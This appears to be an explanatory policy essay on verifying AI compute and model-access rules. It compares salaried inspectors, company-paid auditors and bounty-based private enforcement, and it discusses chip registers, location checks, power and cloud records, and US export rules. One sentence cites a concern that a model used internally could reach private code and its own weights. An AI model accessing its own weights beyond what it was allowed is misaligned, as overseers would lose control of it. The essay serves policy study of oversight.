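# Designing inspection of AI compute and model access: salaried inspectors, company-paid auditors and private enforcement

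## What is inspected and who can do the inspecting

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. A company trains a model by running software that adjusts these numbers, over weeks of calculation on thousands of specialised chips, until the model does useful things with text, images or code. A government that wants some control over the results can limit the computing power that goes into making a model, or limit who may use the model afterwards. Neither limit does much unless someone checks that it is followed. The checker could be a civil servant, an audit firm hired by the company, an employee who contacts a tip line, or an injured customer who sues, and the choice among them affects which violations come to light.

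### Compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers measure it in operations, meaning single arithmetic steps, or in chips and the hours they run. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, often over weeks on thousands of chips. These are high-end chips, unlike those in phones, and are made for data centres, the large buildings that supply them with power and cooling.

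Rules on training usually set a threshold in total operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Crossing these thresholds triggers duties, whereas a true ceiling would ban training runs above it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes such a ceiling from a stricter rule that bans all training and lets chips run only permitted models. The ceiling would allow some training, but Lui thinks it is arguably harder to verify.

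US export rules instead set a capacity threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides remote computing above the threshold to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rules' own score for chip speed. Sites networked into one pool count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the pool among several buildings. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to have known that it exceeded the threshold. Licence terms for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, also require the buyer to screen customers and keep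 unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

Chips suit this kind of rule because people can count them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) finds compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. Training at the frontier takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that can cost billions of dollars, and by one estimate it cites, only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can stop others using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Each chip has a rated speed, and very few firms make them. On figures from 2020 to 2023, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on lithography machines that only one company, ASML, could build.

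Those market shares may shift, and a more basic limit is that a chip count measures computing capacity but not how it is used. Sastry and colleagues concede that an operator might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Even an inspector who finds the building cannot learn which models run in it unless the operator keeps records and hands them over.

### Model access

Model access means who, inside and outside the company, can use a model or its weights (the numbers that training produced), which version they can use, and with which safeguards. Inspectors have a different task for each form of access.

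In hosted access, the company keeps the weights on servers it controls and customers use the model over the internet. The company knows its account holders, can log their requests and can cut them off, so an inspector has a customer list and a log to examine. Once a company releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and there is no customer list. Internal use covers what the company's own staff and automated systems do with a model, sometimes long before any release. Sastry and colleagues warn that some risks may be worse in internal use, because the model could more easily reach private code and its own weights. Hosted access is harder to inspect when customers get different versions of a model. For example, a developer might offer vetted security firms a version that answers advanced hacking questions and give the public one that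 refuses them. An inspector then has to establish which version each customer actually gets.

Access is much harder to count than compute, because a single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips and thieves can steal weights that a company never meant to release. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on use need rules on training to back them up. US export law has recently shifted further towards hardware, as the November 2026 rule also removed the export control on the weights of the most advanced models.

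### Inspection, evaluation, audit and investigation

Writers on AI often use terms such as "audit" and "inspection" loosely. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, uses "audit" to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. Anyone designing an inspection regime needs finer distinctions, because each activity requires different staff and different legal powers. Most of these distinctions are in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the international standards bodies.

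An inspection examines something to determine whether it conforms to requirements. For example, officials might visit a data centre and compare the chips in the racks with the operator's declaration. An AI evaluation is close to what ISO/IEC call testing, which determines a characteristic of something by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory might give a model a hundred hacking tasks and record how many it completes. The score bears on whether the model is legal only if a rule sets a pass mark.

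An audit gathers information and weighs it objectively to determine how far an organisation meets requirements. ISO/IEC add that someone must set the requirements before the audit begins. For example, a firm is auditing when it checks a developer's training records to see whether each run had the approval its permit requires. An investigation, by contrast, starts from suspicion of a particular breach. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, would require the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* (May 2026).

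### The range of enforcers

The table runs from the enforcers closest to the state to those furthest from it.

| Enforcer | Who starts the check | Who pays | Who may punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried inspector: a public official on fixed pay | The agency, on a schedule or on suspicion | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The agency, or a court at its request |
| Dedicated supervision: officials assigned to one company | The officials, continuously | Taxpayers, or the company through fees | The agency, or a court at its request |
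| Company-paid auditor, often under a government licence | The company, when a law, licence or promise calls for an audit | The company | The agency; the auditor can only refuse its approval |
| Rewarded informant | Usually an insider | The violator, if the reward comes out of the penalty | The agency |
| Complainant | Anyone who writes to the agency | The complainant, then the agency if it follows up | The agency |
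| Private litigant | The person who sues | The litigant, who may recover costs on winning | A court |

The last three rows make up private enforcement, in which people outside government detect or prosecute violations through complaints, rewarded tips or lawsuits. How each enforcer is paid affects how hard it looks for violations and what it prefers to find.

Salaried inspectors can have very wide powers. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's national authorities may enter business premises, inspect without notice, demand documents and datasets, read source code under certain conditions, and acquire products to take apart. The EU's AI Office has similar powers over the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under dedicated supervision, inspectors also stay with one institution over time. At the largest banks, for example, the same officials follow a bank from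 month to month and can ask for a document before anyone has revised it for inspection.

Company-paid auditors are the hardest to classify. ISO/IEC define a third party as independent of the organisation under review, and they count an outside body that the organisation controls as part of the organisation. They distinguish independence, meaning freedom from another's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result. An audit firm can be independent and still hope for next year's contract, so Stein and colleagues expect auditors to be lenient where the company selects them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the newest American arrangement, reporting that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of that month, and that each aims to have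 a committee of its own board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The underlying accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so the last column of the table is empty for these auditors.

Other industries divide the work between public bodies and private auditors differently depending on the risk. Stein and colleagues found that in US aviation, public bodies write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public bodies did more of the work where harm to outsiders was potentially severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and verification was expensive. The study describes the arrangements governments have chosen but does not measure whether they work.

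### An over-limit training run

Suppose a company has a permit to train a model with up to 10²⁶ operations. It rents 50,000 chips from a cloud provider. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁹ a second and reaches the limit after about 58 days. The model is still improving, and the managers let the run continue to day 87. By then it has used 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50% more than the permit allows. The managers enter the extra four weeks in the company's records as work for customers.

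Insiders are the first to know about a violation, and they know before it happens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists who would have information about an undeclared use of a known cluster: the researchers and engineers who work on it, the officials who order it, whoever defeats the monitoring, and the staff who manage the machines. If one of them reports on day 50, the agency can stop the run while it is still legal.

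Staff who notice a violation may not report it. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would shield employees and independent contractors of AI companies from retaliation, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It also may not cover the staff who manage these chips, because they work for the cloud provider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats who should be protected as a central question, since wider coverage brings more accountability but may require developers to build extra reporting channels. Our engineer would also earn no reward. The chip-smuggling bill offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected, but only for export violations. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) proposes similar rewards for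 reporting unauthorised training runs. It notes that a company hiding a run by spreading it over hundreds of sites needs a much larger team, which creates more potential informants.

The next possible inspector is the cloud provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can tell whether a job is training or ordinary use, and how much compute it has consumed, largely from information they already have. A provider that knows the limit could therefore notice the overrun at about day 58, and report it if the law requires. This check fails if the company splits the run between two providers, because neither sees the total, or if the company owns its chips, because no provider is involved.

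Officials on dedicated supervision might catch the overrun within days if they follow how the company schedules its machines. A company-paid auditor arrives later, perhaps by months, and works from records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log that such an auditor could use, listing every job with its chip-hours, type, user and model. In the invented case, the permit allows about 69 million chip-hours and the run takes about 104 million, with the extra 35 million recorded in the wrong column. An auditor who only adds up the columns will find nothing wrong. Dean and Larsen consider the basic log too easy to cheat without further checks.

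A salaried inspector on a routine visit sees 50,000 lawful chips and needs either the logs or a tip to go further. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that instruments that could confirm the count independently are not ready. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would have to rely on means such as inspectors and satellites. Complainants hear of the overrun only after release, when a rival might wonder how the model came to be so good. Litigants need an injury to sue over, and although people harmed by chatbots have begun to sue, an over-limit run does not by itself injure anyone who could bring a case.

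So the people who first learn of a violation have no power to punish it. Much of the design problem is getting their information in time to the agency that does, which may be the last to find out.

### Five tests

Such different enforcers can be compared on five tests. The tests draw on Stein and colleagues, who rate auditors on independence, resources, competence and access, and rate the task on criteria that include the sensitivity of its information and the cost of verification.

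Detection is the chance that an enforcer finds a given violation within a stated period. The period matters as much as the chance. An audit certain to reveal a compute overrun in month ten may be less useful than a tip line with an even chance of revealing it in week eight, because by month ten the company has trained the model and may have released it.

An inspector is independent if the company cannot influence the result through control, fees or the hope of future work. Public status does not guarantee independence. Officials are open to capture, in which an enforcer gradually comes to serve the interests of those it inspects, and Stein and colleagues note that many auditors appointed by public bodies also do consulting work that creates conflicts of interest.

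A competent enforcer needs skill and the means to use it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An enforcer that is competent this year may therefore not stay competent. As for means, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that an auditor who can examine a model's internal activity should outperform one who sees only its inputs and outputs, and that more data or compute may make some important audits possible when a company refuses that access.

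The enforcer must also be able to see what it needs without leaking it. Model weights and training methods are valuable to rivals and foreign governments, and a report on a model's weaknesses can show people how to misuse it. An engineer who reports from inside the company has already seen the secret information, while an outside auditor has to be given access to it, and a lawsuit may bring evidence into open court.

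Cost includes the burden on companies as well as the public budget. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for AI auditing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes a toolkit for judging inspection systems. It warns against judging a system by cost alone, because a cheap one may achieve little, but adds that even an effective system will not last if its costs are ignored. It also warns that benefits are hard to measure. For example, a fall in food poisoning may have little to do with food inspectors, since they neither cook nor eat the food.

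## Choosing how the enforcer is paid

Governments have paid enforcers fixed salaries, fees for each task, and bounties, which depend on finding a violation or collecting a penalty. Economists have modeled how each form of pay affects enforcement. The United States and Britain used fees and bounties widely before moving most of their enforcers to salaries.

### When a penalty deters

The theory starts from a calculation usually credited to the economist Gary Becker, in Becker (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

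detection probability × penalty > gain from the violation.

Suppose an illegal training run would earn a company $100 million. If the enforcer detects 5% of such runs, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to make the run unprofitable on average. The minimum penalty falls to $500 million if the enforcer detects 20% of runs, and to $200 million if it detects 50%.

Detection costs money, whereas a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. Polinsky (1979), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, explains that when offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy therefore combines the largest fine they can pay with a low chance of detection. An agency that doubles the fine from $1 billion to $2 billion can halve the chance of detection from 10% to 5% and deter the same violations.

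This policy is available only if the law allows such fines. If a statute caps the penalty at $50 million, a company that is certain to be caught still keeps $50 million of its $100 million gain. Polinsky calls offenders "undeterrable" when their gain exceeds the largest possible fine. Fines alone won't deter them, whoever the enforcer is, because even a perfect enforcer can only raise detection to 100%. The designer should therefore compare the cap with the likely gain before considering how to pay the enforcer. A cap set as a share of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, at least grows with the company.

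The agency might also confiscate the gain, for example by ordering the company to delete the model. If caught, the company would then pay the $50 million fine and lose the $100 million gain, so the law would deter the run if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. At a 5% chance, confiscation would reduce the necessary fine only from $2 billion to $1.9 billion.

### Well-paid posts and payment by results

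The condition assumes that a violator pays the full penalty once an official has found the violation. The violator could instead bribe the official. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) models the bribe as a share of the fine that depends on the official's bargaining power. If the two split a $2 billion fine evenly, the company pays $1 billion. With a 5% chance of detection, its expected cost is $50 million, so the violation worth $100 million is profitable again.

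Officials can also threaten to frame the innocent, which weakens deterrence too, because a company that might have to pay anyway saves less by obeying. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which officials extract 70% of the fine as a bribe and can frame an innocent person 30% as often as they detect a guilty one. The law then deters offenses that gain the offender up to $539, instead of up to $1,100. The expected cost of the illegal training run would fall in the same proportion, from $100 million to $49 million.

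*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed two ways the state might pay officials to stay honest. The state could monitor officials and pay them enough that they fear losing their jobs, or it could give enforcers a share in the claim against the violator.

High pay deters inspectors from taking bribes because they would lose that income if they were dismissed. Suppose an inspector earns $100,000 a year more than in any other job and expects to stay for 20 years. Ignoring interest, the post is worth an extra $2 million. If the agency catches one bribe-taker in four, taking a bribe costs the inspector $500,000 on average, so a larger offer becomes tempting. Becker and Stigler suggested that the state could recover the cost of the higher pay by charging officials an entrance fee when they take the job.

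This may work for a restaurant inspector, but a company facing a $2 billion fine could offer our inspector a thousand times the $500,000 and still save $1.5 billion. No plausible salary can match that, so the agency also needs heavy penalties for bribery and a way to check an official's findings. Private employers also seem not to rely on pay alone to keep their staff honest. Dickens, Katz, Lang and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, ask why firms spend so much on monitoring employees when simple theory implies they should monitor little and set very large penalties. The most plausible reasons they find are that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishment hurts morale. Both are consistent with firms paying premium wages as well.

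Payment by results goes much further. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) attributes to Becker and Stigler a version in which private firms would investigate and prosecute violations, keeping the whole fine if they won and paying the defendant's legal costs if they lost. An enforcer due $2 billion from a conviction would have no reason to accept a smaller bribe. Polinsky and Shavell agree that high rewards can eliminate bribery, but warn that such rewards also make framing innocent people more profitable.

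### Too much enforcement or too little

Landes and Posner raised a different objection, that enforcers who keep the fines will enforce too much. The state sets a very high fine so that it can spend less on detection, but a high fine leads private enforcers to spend more on it, because each conviction earns them more.

Polinsky replied that they may also do too little. A hypothetical industry shows when each side is right. Ten companies each have one chance a year to profit from an illegal run. The possible gains are spread evenly between zero and $200 million, so they average the $100 million used above. The fine is $2 billion. Each percentage point in the chance of detection costs $40 million a year across the industry. The calculation uses the formulas from Polinsky's example.

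| Detection probability | Companies that violate | Yearly cost of detection | Expected yearly fines | Profit for enforcers who keep the fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6 | $160 million | $480 million | $320 million |
| 5% | 5 | $200 million | $500 million | $300 million |
| 8% | 2 | $320 million | $320 million | zero |
| 10% | none | $400 million | zero | loss of $400 million |

In the first case, each violation does $140 million of harm. An agency that weighs the harm, the companies' gains and the cost of detection will choose a detection rate of 5%. Private enforcers would make a profit of $300 million a year at that rate, so more of them would enter the business until detection reached 8% and the profit was gone. The result is the overenforcement that Landes and Posner describe. The enforcers spend another $120 million a year to prevent three violations that would have cost society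 only about $30 million, after subtracting the violators' own gains.

Now suppose each violation does $1 billion of harm. The agency should go to 10%, where every company obeys. Moving from 8% to 10% costs $80 million and prevents two violations with a net harm of about $1.6 billion. Private enforcers will not make that move, because their income comes from fines and there would be none at 10%. Polinsky shows that when the harm is large enough, public enforcement is better even if it costs much more.

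The two papers differ partly because Landes and Posner assume that the best policy always leaves some offences undeterred. That assumption is reasonable for parking or petty theft, but harder to accept for rules meant to prevent a catastrophe, where the aim may be no violations at all.

A single private enforcer with a monopoly holds back, unlike competing enforcers, because it knows that deterrence reduces its income. In the example it stops at 4%, where profit is highest. Landes and Posner count this restraint as an advantage because they expect too much enforcement, but it is a serious defect where harm is large. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a later paper on enforcers rewarded by the number of detections, strengthens Polinsky's argument that such enforcers may avoid intense monitoring because strong deterrence would cut their revenue.

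### Adjusting the bounty

The state does not have to pay the enforcer the whole fine. Polinsky finds that when enforcers compete, the state can get almost any detection rate it wants by setting the right bounty. In the example, a bounty of $800 million per conviction would hold detection at 5%. But a convicted violator would still owe $2 billion, so the enforcer and the violator would again both gain from a bribe of, say, $1.2 billion.

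A high detection rate requires a bounty larger than the fine. To reach 9.5%, the state would have to pay about $8 billion per conviction, because at that rate enforcers would catch a violator only about once in 21 years. A bounty that large would give firms an obvious reason to invent violations. If one firm has a monopoly on enforcement, no bounty will raise the detection rate above 5% in the example, because the firm would catch fewer violators beyond that point.

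Landes and Posner describe several other problems that arise whatever the size of the payment. An enforcer may wait until a crime is completed, because the penalty is then heavier than for an attempt. In the earlier example of a run that reached its legal limit on day 58, a bounty hunter who learned of the plan on day 50 would earn more by saying nothing for another week. Fear that a rival will report first may limit such waiting, but few outsiders would have the information.

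Violators could also collect the bounty themselves. A company that learns that investigators are getting close might arrange for a friendly firm to report it, and so recover most of its fine. The state can bar offenders from rewards, but Landes and Posner think it would be hard to exclude agents secretly acting for them.

Private enforcers also have little reason to overlook harmless breaches. Most rules unintentionally forbid some conduct, which public officials quietly ignore, but an enforcer paid from fines pursues any case that earns more than it costs. If a compute rule sets the same fine for a misfiled log and a concealed training run, enforcers will mostly pursue misfiled logs because they are easier to prove. A designer who uses bounties should watch for a growing number of trivial cases, and for cases brought only after the harm is done.

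Landes and Posner point out that police also frame and entrap people, and they see no good evidence that private enforcers would do so more often, so they do not conclude that public enforcement is better in practice. They also expect framing to be a poor investment in general, since proving a case usually costs less for the side telling the truth.

They do predict that private enforcement should work for broken contracts. The victim knows who broke the contract, so the chance of identifying the violator is close to 100% and nobody needs to be paid to search. Offences that are easy to conceal and have no obvious victim, such as tax evasion, need an investigator. An over-limit training run is much more like tax evasion than a broken contract.

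### Fees and bounties in American government

American officials once earned much of their income in the ways these models describe. In the nineteenth century, prosecutors received a fee for each conviction and tax collectors took a percentage of the evaded taxes they uncovered. Parrillo's *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* (2014) summarises his history of how lawmakers replaced such payments with salaries between 1780 and 1940. He distinguishes payments by people who wanted a service from bounties for acting against unwilling people.

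Officials were helpful when they earned fees for a service people wanted. Clerks who earned a fee for each new citizen read the law generously and naturalised immigrants faster than their salaried successors did. But they also lost the fee whenever they refused someone. Around 1900, groups opposed to immigration lobbied for salaried examiners who could refuse applicants. Conservationists similarly helped to replace the fee-paid officers who granted public land to settlers. Auditors paid by the AI developers they inspect are in much the same position as these clerks.

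Bounties, by contrast, were meant to get officials to enforce unpopular laws. Early American enforcers were often unpaid neighbours who served part-time. They could act against the occasional offender but would not enforce laws that their whole community disliked. From the middle of the nineteenth century, legislators passed more such laws, including new taxes and bans on alcohol, and offered officials bounties for enforcing them.

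The bounties produced plenty of enforcement but, according to Parrillo, did not reduce resistance to the laws and may have increased it. He explains this with modern research in psychology and sociology, which suggests that governments cannot achieve mass compliance through deterrence alone and that people are more willing to obey an authority whose motives seem disinterested. Lawmakers switched to salaries so that the public would trust the officials more.

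Parrillo prefers this account to the familiar one, in which salaries arrived as part of a professional bureaucracy with secure careers. American salaries often came without such careers. District attorneys, for example, went on salary but still had to stand for election every few years. His history is better evidence of why lawmakers changed the system than of how much compliance improved afterwards. It does show that the form of pay can change how willing people are to obey, a drawback that the economic models omit.

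### Britain's factory inspectors

England also relied on private enforcement for centuries. Landes and Posner describe a system with no public prosecutors, in which the authorities paid bounties for convictions and split fines between the Crown and the enforcer. People who brought cases for a share of the fine were called common informers.

Britain's first factory laws followed this pattern. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act 1802 offered informers half of certain fines and had local magistrates appoint unpaid visitors to inspect the mills. The Cotton Mills and Factories Act 1819 limited children's hours more widely but created no inspectors. The workers who knew most about violations risked their jobs if they informed, and the magistrates who heard the cases might well know the mill owner.

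The Factory Act 1833 created four salaried inspectors for textile mills. They could enter a mill whenever it was working, question people under oath, make regulations, and try cases as magistrates. Their salary, about £1,000 a year, was generous for the time and did not depend on convictions.

There were still only four inspectors for thousands of mills, and their assistants at first had no general right to enter the workrooms. Children's ages were hard to prove because England and Wales did not register births nationally until 1837, so inspectors relied on surgeons' certificates, which were often based on little more than the child's appearance. The maximum fine for most offences was £20, which a large mill could easily afford. In 1844 Parliament gave the assistants a right of entry and took away the inspectors' powers to make regulations and try cases.

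The effect of the salaries is hard to isolate because the 1833 Act changed the inspectors' pay and legal powers together. The remaining weaknesses came from low staffing, weak evidence and small fines, and a different pay system would not have fixed any of these. A factory inspector could see a child at a machine but needed a certificate of the child's age to know whether the work was legal, much as an inspector in a data centre needs the operator's records.

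### A few rich and opaque companies

The economic models describe large populations of offenders, such as drivers who double-park. Several of their assumptions fail for frontier AI, which has perhaps a dozen developers.

With so few companies, nobody can measure the detection probability. Suppose that five of the ten companies in the example violate the rule every year and the agency detects 5% of violations. The agency then has a 46% chance of finding nothing in three years, which is the same result it would get if every company complied. An agency cannot calibrate its fines to a detection rate it does not know, so it needs another way to test itself, such as planting known violations for its inspectors to find.

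Competition among bounty hunters would also be weak. Even at 8% detection, they would together spend $320 million a year and win a case about once every six years. Few firms could survive on such infrequent income, and fewer still could hire people who understand AI training. There would probably be only one or two private enforcers, which is close to the monopoly case that no bounty can correct.

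In the models, an offender's wealth limits the fine. The largest AI developers could pay several billion dollars, so the statute is more likely to limit their fines. But they can also afford larger bribes and longer court cases, and a violation that puts a company ahead of its rivals may gain it far more than $100 million.

The argument that framing innocent companies is a poor investment is weaker when the evidence is hard to interpret. A true accusation costs less to prove than a false one only if the court can tell them apart. When the evidence consists of training logs that few people understand, a mistaken or invented accusation may be as persuasive as a correct one. Guilty companies are also harder to catch because outsiders cannot see their records. A larger bounty does little to help those outsiders, but it may persuade an engineer who already knows of a violation to report it.

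Parrillo's point about trust concerned mass compliance, so it applies more narrowly to a dozen companies. Inspectors need engineers to answer questions frankly and companies not to fight every request for data, and both would have reason to be guarded with an official who earned a percentage of the fine. Rewards for private informants and litigants, which American law now offers in several fields, may do less damage to trust. Parrillo suggests that the public does not see these people as part of the government, so the state can still present itself as disinterested.

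The assumption that most favours salaries is that the public agency acts in society's interest. Polinsky's agency chooses the level of enforcement that is best for society, and Landes and Posner compare private enforcement with an ideal public enforcer. Real officials on fixed pay gain nothing from finding a violation and may lose a comfortable working relationship by reporting one. A salary removes the motive to invent violations or wait for them to grow, but officials need some other reason to look for them, such as inspection schedules they cannot quietly skip and regular checks on what they missed.

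## Deciding what to check and how often

An agency must decide what its inspectors will check before it can schedule inspections. For compute, the options are chip registers, location checks, site visits, power and network readings, cloud customer records, and measurements of what the chips are doing. Counting chips is cheap and well understood. Measurements of their use are newer, and operators have more ways to falsify them. Model access leaves very little physical trace, so inspectors depend mostly on the developer's records.

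### Counting and locating chips

A chip register lists each controlled chip by serial number, with its owner and declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors use the serial numbers to confirm that the right chips are in a data centre, and count the chips to make sure none is missing. A match shows that the declared chips were in the building on the day of the visit. The check needs no new technology, but the register has to be complete. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smugglers probably took more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. A register started today would omit those chips unless someone reconstructed the old sales records.

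*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) says an inspector can check whether a chip is where the register says it should be by visiting, asking for a live video tour, or using a delay-based check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer. An operator can slow the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem nearer.

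Avellar includes delay-based checks among the methods the US government could introduce within about a year, at fairly low cost, because recent chips can already prove their identity electronically. The checks reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, which are switched off. They also cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia passes even if every job on it comes from a company in Beijing.

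In December 2026, Congress was close to making location checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification for advanced chips and manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early November, the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). A month later, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Nvidia has announced that it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are,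 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga argues for basing export restrictions on how easily people can smuggle or misuse a chip, which would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build in such checks.

Inspectors can already visit sites to read serial numbers, look behind doors and talk to staff. Avellar considers visits effective but too laborious for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less but are easier to stage, particularly now that AI can generate convincing footage. Physical visits can be staged too. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that smugglers staged hardware for a chip inspection.

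Inspectors who visit only declared sites will not find undeclared ones. To find hidden clusters, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining suppliers' documents, satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media, then inspecting the sites that look suspicious. It also borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a building's design. A similar check of a data centre could rule out hidden rooms. These methods should work best on large clusters, which need unusual amounts of power and cooling. A site with several hundred chips may look like any other server room from outside.

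### Power, network and customer records

Power accounting, another proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compares the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should use. Suppose each chip in the 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier example of an over-limit run draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The site should then draw 70 megawatts. If it draws 77, inspectors should look for another 5,000 chips. But if their estimate could be off by 5%, up to 2,500 undeclared chips could go unnoticed.

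Inspectors can get power readings from the electricity company instead of relying on the operator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for rough detection of large computing sites. On its own, it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and as of April 2026 Ansari had found no published study of its false alarm rate. Inspectors in Malaysia may soon be able to compare data centres' power use with their chip imports, since the trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose both, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

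Network readings help because chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small, separate groups. An operator can measure the volume of this traffic without reading its contents. Heavy traffic between two buildings may also show that their chips are working on the same training run. The evidence is weaker when a developer spreads training over many small sites, especially if different providers own them and no one sees all the traffic.

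Cloud providers' billing records can reveal an overrun unless the company owns its chips or splits the run between providers. Ansari rates these records as usable today, and describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal limit. In the earlier example, the limit was about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the limit would come at about 35 million. A customer that split 69 million chip-hours evenly among three providers would use 23 million at each and trigger no warning. The agency can close this gap only if providers report to a common register and agree on who the customer is.

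Identifying the customer takes a separate check. Avellar describes automated searches of company filings that can reveal a hidden owner, and suggests comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business. A company that has never sold software, for example, should have to explain why it needs 10,000 AI chips. Avellar recommends using the ownership search to screen customers before a sale, but not for continuous monitoring, because ownership and use can both change afterwards.

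### Chips rented through overseas data centres

In November 2026 the United States introduced an export rule that relies heavily on customer records. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared free to rent them in other countries, and data centres in South-East Asia grew to meet the demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with the interim rule described in the first section. It applies when a data centre provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries.

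The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts renting covered chips to a restricted company above the threshold, the operator needs a licence for the change of use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. An inspector therefore cannot rely on the declaration from the original shipment and needs the current customer list.

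That list may not be enough. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers lawful customers that use the chips to train or provide models for restricted companies. For example, a Singaporean software firm might rent the chips and sell the finished service to a client in Shanghai that the data centre's operator has never heard of.

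The threshold equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure that The Vanguard USA repeats. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 750 chips would take more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and over ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers customers much too small to train a frontier model at one site. To rent 50,000 chips while staying below the threshold, a developer would have to use 67 separate data centres. If it trained one model across them, they would count as a single linked centre, but an inspector could confirm the link only from traffic or job records.

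The rule also creates part of a chip register. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with a US parent are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report of each transaction. National Law Review lists the required details, including the product, quantity, destination and the parties' ultimate owners. Serial numbers are not required, so an inspector could use the reports to work out how many chips a site should have, but not which ones.

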